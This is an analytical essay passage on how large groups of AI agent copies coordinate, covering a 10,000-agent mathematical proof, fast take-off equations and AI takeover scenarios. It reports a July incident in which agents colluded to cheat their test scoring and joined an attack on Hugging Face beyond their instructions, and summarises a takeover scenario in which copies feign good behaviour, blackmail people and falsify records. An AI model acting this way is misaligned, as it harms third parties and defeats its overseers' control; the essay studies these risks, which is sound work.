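Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. The survey measured impressions rather than behaviour, but it suggests that people do not see human organisations as especially coherent.

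People also use something like resets. American law requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to hand over after five years, so that the partner does not grow too close to the client. If a successor takes six months to learn the business, the post is productive 90 per cent of the time, the same as for a copy that takes 10 hours to learn its job and is reset every 100 hours. An AI can restore exactly the state that it tested, whereas the audit firm has to accept a successor with different habits and loyalties. But that successor may notice something the last partner missed, while a restored copy has the same blind spots as before.

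## Two large groups of copies in 2026

Most of the experiments on coordination used fewer than 100 agents. In 2026, two much larger groups of agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each worked together for days. In September, about 10,000 agents solved a famous mathematical problem. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found one another and formed a common plan. Nearly all the agents in each group were copies of a single model, though neither case was a controlled experiment.

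### How OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

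On 1 September, OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important ones. It divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and agents could message others in their group. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions. Proving A or B would show that fluid motion stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so it paid for work in both directions without knowing which would succeed. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

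After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them through new prompts. The successful group received such prompts. This resembles a firm whose head office reads reports from its divisions and sends out a digest. It differs greatly from the direct exchange of internal states that Patel predicts.

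People steered the work. They chose the problems and added some easier ones, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the Millennium problems, moved agents from the other problems to it and gave them the Euler result. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. The effort is therefore weak evidence about whether 10,000 copies would choose a good project themselves, or notice that another group's success was a reason to change their plans.

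The agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agent started on any of the problems. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, it reached its result after about 50 hours, which left about 38 hours for the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes.

### Counting the messages

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. For 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. The true averages may be lower because the totals appear to include other groups that tried the problem.

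Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million possible pairs. Even if every message had gone between a different pair, about 95 per cent of the pairs would never have exchanged one. Some messages may have had many readers, but the agents are unlikely to have read everything. At 100 tokens a message, the messages would total 270 million tokens, about 20 times as much as the average agent wrote. The pair count in Brooks's argument did not limit this group, because most pairs did not need to talk.

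Messages also seem to have been a small part of the agents' output. The agents sent one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so if a message averaged 500 tokens, messages made up about 1 per cent of what they wrote. This doesn't count the effort of reading them. On the other problems, agents sent about one message for every 77,000 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents may have messaged more often because their group was larger, or because they had more progress to report. OpenAI doesn't give enough detail about the other groups to tell.

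### Why a proof suits many attempts

Solving a mathematical problem takes only one successful attempt. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A failed attempt wastes computing but doesn't damage anyone else's work the way a bad change to a shared program can.

A computer can also check the result. In 17 hours, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the agents' finished proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and had it checked. Copies that all make the same mistake can persuade one another, but they can't get a faulty proof past the checker. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. Few business plans or military strategies can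 be tested this reliably.

A checker doesn't help if none of the copies finds the right approach, though. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a model will never find it, however many times it tries, adding copies can't raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk by encouraging groups to explore different approaches and by letting agents read a stored copy of the internet.

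The agents also had human work to build on. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved layers of fluid motion into a motion that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining problem was to make that force smooth. The credit is in dispute, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies taking its approach from Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were using AI on closely related problems.

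The finished proof is harder to explain as one lucky attempt among thousands. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* has ten main sections, the last of which begins on page 116. The proof constructs a spiralling flow and then corrects it in stages, until the terms that grow without limit cancel and leave only a smooth force. The stages depend on one another, so a change to the original flow could force changes to the corrections, and some of the agents had to make all the parts fit together.

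OpenAI does not say how many agents contributed to the final argument. Thousands may have contributed pieces, or a few dozen may have written it while the rest explored approaches that failed. The first possibility would be much stronger evidence that copies can coordinate at this scale. In either case, the steps that had to be done in sequence, which set the limit in Amdahl's law, took no more than 88 hours.

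### No smaller group for comparison

OpenAI has not reported a run on the same problem with fewer agents. The Euler group had about a hundredth as many agents, but it solved a different problem and, unlike the Navier–Stokes group, could not start from the Euler result. The model also improved during the Navier–Stokes effort, so better copies may have contributed as much to the success as having more of them.

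If the proof really needed 130 billion tokens, 100 agents working at the same pace would have taken 100 times as long. That is about five months if the large group did most of its work in 38 hours, or a year if it took the full 88. The large group would then have saved months, even if its members were no more efficient than those of a small team. But 100 agents might have found the proof with far fewer tokens, in which case much of the large group's work was redundant. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, or a few hundred dollars per agent. At that price, a company or an AI with money can afford a lot of redundant work when it needs an answer within a week.

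### A common aim that nobody assigned

The agents in July formed their own goal, whereas people set the goal in the September effort. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep most of them apart. About 1,200 of the agents found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

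The agents came to share an aim because their individual aims were similar. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and each wanted a passing score. A general way to cheat the scoring would have helped them all, so they had reason to look for one together. They hoped to learn more about how the scoring worked from the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and only 21 as wanting to help the other agents or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications closely. Still, they suggest that most of the agents worked together because their interests overlapped, and that loyalty to the group played a smaller part.

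The agents both divided and duplicated their work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, partly because it thought there were "too many duplicate efforts". Agents often waited when a colleague asked them to, and dropped plans after an objection. When an agent responsible for a shared piece of work stopped responding, a teammate waited, announced a countdown and took over, and the first agent thanked it on returning. Other attempts went badly, such as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

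Deference to peers also helped bad decisions spread. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but few held back for that reason. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Vaid found the same tendency to follow colleagues in his experiments on cheating.

### Sacrifice and shared mistakes

Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, as Shulman expected members of a superorganism to do. But many of them thought they had little to lose. One that still had a large amount of computing left decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Two others were more reluctant than members of Shulman's superorganism would be. One had promised to take part in a risky experiment but tried to delay it by two hours, and appears to have gone ahead only after a colleague pressed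 it to keep its word. The other prepared an experiment but withdrew after judging that it put its own task at too much risk.

The agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, rarely asked for anything in return, and, as far as METR could see, did not leave the common work to others. By contrast, the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment often kept facts to themselves. OpenAI thinks the collaboration began as a side effect of training in which agents work together on the same task. If so, training can make copies cooperate, as Epoch AI expects, but copies may also cooperate when a developer wants to keep them apart.

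The agents were cooperating on a problem that did not exist. Most of them already had the answers the test asked for, but they had read a description of the test and concluded that the scoring would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this. Hundreds of agents worked on the problem for days, and OpenAI says this did not raise their scores. People who had read the same description might have made the same assumption. In this group, though, cooperation meant that the mistake wasted more work, because the agents built large joint projects on it.

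METR believes the group reached some intermediate goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time. It is less sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

### Goals that did not have to be divided

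In both cases, one member's success could benefit the whole group. All 10,000 mathematical agents achieved their goal when any of them completed the proof, and a reliable way to cheat the test would have worked for every agent that needed it. Neither group had to decide who would keep the proceeds, which copies would go on running, or what to do next. By contrast, only one copy could succeed in Anthropic's programming-language experiment, and the copies there fought one another.

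The closest either group came to such a dispute was over shared equipment. One agent in the Hugging Face incident complained that another was blocking its team's work and had "ignored our pause requests". The group had no owner or court to settle it, though its members had invented rules about who could stop whom.

Both groups were also short-lived. The Navier–Stokes effort, for which OpenAI supplied the computing, ended within days. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control, so nobody knows whether they would have kept working together. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their work on to two later generations over several weeks, so a plan can outlast the copies that made it. Neither group had to keep money or computers for months while its members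 diverged through their different jobs and experience.

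## What coordination limits mean for a fast take-off

An AI that made many copies of itself could gain overwhelming power by having them design better AI, with each generation building a stronger one. It could also use them to earn, steal or seize resources while people tried to stop it. Coordination losses would slow the copies in both cases, but only models of AI research quantify those losses.

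### The research equation

Many forecasts of AI progress use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^f × N^k.

A is the level of technology, N is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. In AI research, A usually stands for software quality, measured by how much work the software does with a given amount of computing. The exponent f describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If f is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so a fixed team keeps the same percentage growth rate. If f is below 1, discoveries get harder to find and a fixed team's percentage growth slows.

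Coordination limits affect the speed of progress through k, the exponent that relates the number of researchers to that speed. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work or hold one another up, k is below 1, and the shortfall in speed is the parallelisation penalty. If k is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.

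AI could greatly increase N. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such company already has enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, roughly 1,000 times as many, if AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs. With k at 0.5, 1,000 times more copies make research about 32 times as fast, so a year's progress takes 11 to 12 days. With k at 0.75, research is 178 times as fast and a year's progress takes two days. A fast take-off is therefore possible even with a heavy penalty, if nothing else slows the research.

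The research organisation Forethought is more cautious in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It estimates that AI software efficiency has been doubling about every six months. Its rough guess is that the doubling time would fall to a month or two once AI did all the research, a speed-up of only three to six times.

### When progress keeps accelerating

Better software lets each copy run on less computing power, so the same computers can run more copies, which improve the software further. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing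 with each doubling.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Progress then becomes infinite after eight months. No real process could do that, but progress does speed up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

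Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same condition from the research equation. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing, C, then N is C × A, and

dA/dt = C^k × A^(f + k).

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(f + k − 1). The growth rate rises without limit only if f + k is greater than 1. If the sum is 1, growth is exponential. If the sum is less than 1, the growth rate falls, though it may start very high.

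A parallelisation penalty therefore doesn't rule out runaway growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, has default values of 0.4 for k and, in this notation, 0.68 for f. They add up to 1.08, so each doubling takes about 95 per cent as long as the last. If those values describe human researchers, progress would still accelerate with copies that coordinate somewhat worse than people, as long as k stayed above 0.32. But the margin is small. One calculation in GATE uses 0.14 for k. With f unchanged, the sum would be 0.82 and each doubling would take 13 per cent longer than the last.

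Researchers rarely measure k on its own. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, which gives the ratio

r = k/(1 − f).

This ratio is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. It is greater than 1 exactly when f + k is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates and adds a new one, for the efficiency of running AI models, in the last row.

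| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a fizzle. That estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill, whose *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that the whole debate rests on weak data and badly specified models. Forethought lowered its best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was also growing each year when past improvements were made. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the evidence as inconclusive. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave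 a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high level of general ability.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appears and r stays between about 1.2 and 1.9 after AI takes over all the research.

The size of the parallelisation penalty can't be inferred from an estimate of r, because a low k and a high f can give the same ratio as a high k and a low f. But the penalty still affects the timing. In an example from Forethought, r is 3 and there is no penalty. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 19 days, and the model reaches infinity in under three months. With the same r but k at 0.5, the second doubling takes 24 days and the model needs almost five months. Poor coordination therefore delays the explosion by about two months in this example.

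### A ceiling on useful copies

All these calculations assume that k stays the same however many copies there are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same kind of equation in 2025. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a constant k is implausible. A constant k implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short, yet no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. The engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

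Trammell proposes that the tools for dividing and recombining work set a ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at once. These tools include software for running teams of agents and an accurate factory simulator, which would let engineers test many changes in parallel. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the ceiling never limits research. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

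Copies can start with the same weights and context and share experiment records without years of training, so Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. After that, raising it further is an ordinary research problem. Shared errors could keep the ceiling low for some kinds of work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make copies more varied than human colleagues.

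### Faster and more capable copies

An AI that gains little from running more copies can use its computing power for something else. For example, it may be able to run fewer copies at a higher speed, whereas a company can't pay its engineers to think ten times as fast.

Suppose an AI can run either 1,000 copies at human speed or 100 copies at ten times that speed. With k at 0.5, the 1,000 copies do research 32 times as fast as one copy at human speed. The 100 faster copies do it 100 times as fast, with a factor of 10 from their number and another 10 from their speed. With k at 0.75, the figures are 178 and 316. Speed also shortens the steps that have to happen in order.

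Running a copy ten times as fast may take more than ten times the computing. It is still a better use of computing than adding copies if it takes less than 100 times as much when k is 0.5, or less than about 22 times as much when k is 0.75. The worse copies are at coordinating, the more an AI gains by making them faster instead of adding more. The chips limit how fast a copy can run, and a copy that has to wait a week for an experiment gains little from thinking quickly in the meantime.

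The AI could also make each copy more capable. Epoch AI pointed out that extra computing can be used for better training as well as for more copies. Tadepalli objects to the usual research equation because it treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

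Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but progress still depends on people doing the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

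Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Efficiency and capability both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49 per cent of runs. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of runs. Capability has improved quickly enough that the supply of AI labour is the likelier constraint, so AI research still seems to need the extra workers that copying provides.

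That supply may start small. Forethought notes that the first AI able to do everything an expert does might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of the expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. However, Ord points out that models in which A measures only efficiency may understate how fast AI could improve, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

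### Experiments, training and construction

A perfectly coordinated group of copies would still need computers to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether thinking can replace experiments. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

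Whitfill and Wu found that labour and computing replaced each other easily when they counted raw computing. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, which grow more expensive every year, extra labour was almost useless without extra experiments. If the second measure is right, adding copies soon stops helping and k hardly matters. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if f alone were greater than 1, which they find implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

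Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a figure reported for OpenAI in 2024. Copies might also learn more from each experiment. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing, and a large group of copies could check every experiment for mistakes before running it.

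Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues put the largest runs at three months or more. Ord shows that if each generation of AI takes three months to produce the next, ten generations take two and a half years, however much each one improves on the last. Progress can still be very fast, but the most extreme forecasts, in which modelled progress reaches infinity in a finite time, require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. Forethought thinks developers could shorten that time. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a new system with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time.

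Most of these models hold the number of chips fixed, because building chip factories and data centres takes years. Outside AI research, more of the work is physical. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Copies would have to wait for factories, deliveries and clinical trials, as people do. The more a plan depends on such steps, the less it matters whether copies coordinate better or worse than people.

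### Gaining resources against opposition

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower people without being smarter than them, because there could be so many copies. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky uses estimates that training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 operations, while running one copy would take about 10^14 a second. The computers that trained the system could then run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

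People could switch the computers off, so Karnofsky imagines the copies behaving well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's records show useful work while they did something else. They would use the safe servers to develop weapons and find more allies, and would act openly only when they expected to win.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate against people and asks what would follow, so the argument is not evidence that they would coordinate. The assumption is also strong, because in some versions of the scenario the AI systems that people rely on for defence join the revolt. These could include competing companies' models, which have different weights. Even copies of one model sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment when their instructions conflicted. Such a large group would also have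 trouble keeping its plans secret. If each of 300 million copies had a one in a million chance of acting too early, about 300 would do so. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI.

Finding useful work for 300 million copies at once would also be hard. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and decide who needed to talk to whom. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to organise, since each can have its own area, but even 1,000 analysts have to do things in the right order and avoid contradicting one another. New products also need physical prototypes, trials and regulators' approval. Rival countries would be building their own human-level AI, and might attack if they thought they were about to lose the race.

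These objections weaken the inference from 300 million copies to the power of 300 million people, but the conclusion may not depend on having that many copies. A much smaller group could be dangerous if it controlled important weapons or computer systems. Much of what it would need also comes from work that divides easily, such as earning money from separate freelance jobs or finding flaws in separate programs.

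An AI's human opponents would have coordination problems too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, has argued from the Spanish conquest of the Americas that a takeover may require little unity. In 1520, while Hernán Cortés was trying to control the Aztec capital, the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left the capital, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's faction fought a war with that of his former partner, Diego de Almagro, and executed him in 1538. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro three years later, but Spain kept both territories despite the infighting.

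The Spanish won despite these quarrels partly because their opponents were divided too. The Inca empire was just emerging from a civil war when Pizarro arrived, and thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs, fought for Cortés. By this argument, copies of an AI need to coordinate only well enough to exploit divisions among the people and AI systems opposing them. In the research equation, the penalty likewise reduces a larger group's advantage but doesn't remove it. If k is 0.5 for both groups, a group of copies 100 times as large as its rival does research ten times as fast.

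The precedent has weaknesses. Smallpox killed a large part of the population during the conquests, and Kokotajlo's examples are expeditions that succeeded. By contrast, Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The conquistadors' infighting also affected who ended up in charge. Copies that fought one another might still collectively take power from people, but any one AI system would be less likely to control the result.

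### Whether AI sped up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing a large part of the routine work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. AI agents and developers at Google also completed one complicated code migration six times as fast as they could have a year earlier.

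Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing and investment. The lack of acceleration is what you would expect from Amdahl's law if people remained the bottleneck. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher works only 1.7 times as fast.

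In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that using AI to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That could be true even if the overall rate of progress has not risen, because AI may now supply improvements that would otherwise have required more people. Progress may also have sped up after October. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, especially when the speaker has a product to promote.

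METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss is clearer evidence of an acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first and longest stage of training, and in this case the text was OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Steady growth in computing can't explain the change, because under the usual relationship between computing and loss, the fall would have slowed. AI help with research might explain it, but so might better training data, a large jump in spending or a method that people discovered. A faster fall in loss also doesn't translate into an equal gain in what a model can do.

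Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains from AI were too small to set off an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close. METR's figure is consistent with that judgement for one company, while Google DeepMind's October report suggests that the gains were not yet widespread.

None of this evidence provides a value for k, because none of the companies reported how the speed of research changed with the number of copies. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort doesn't provide one either, since no smaller group tried the same problem under the same conditions. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research task, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether they can change the point at which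 extra copies stop helping.
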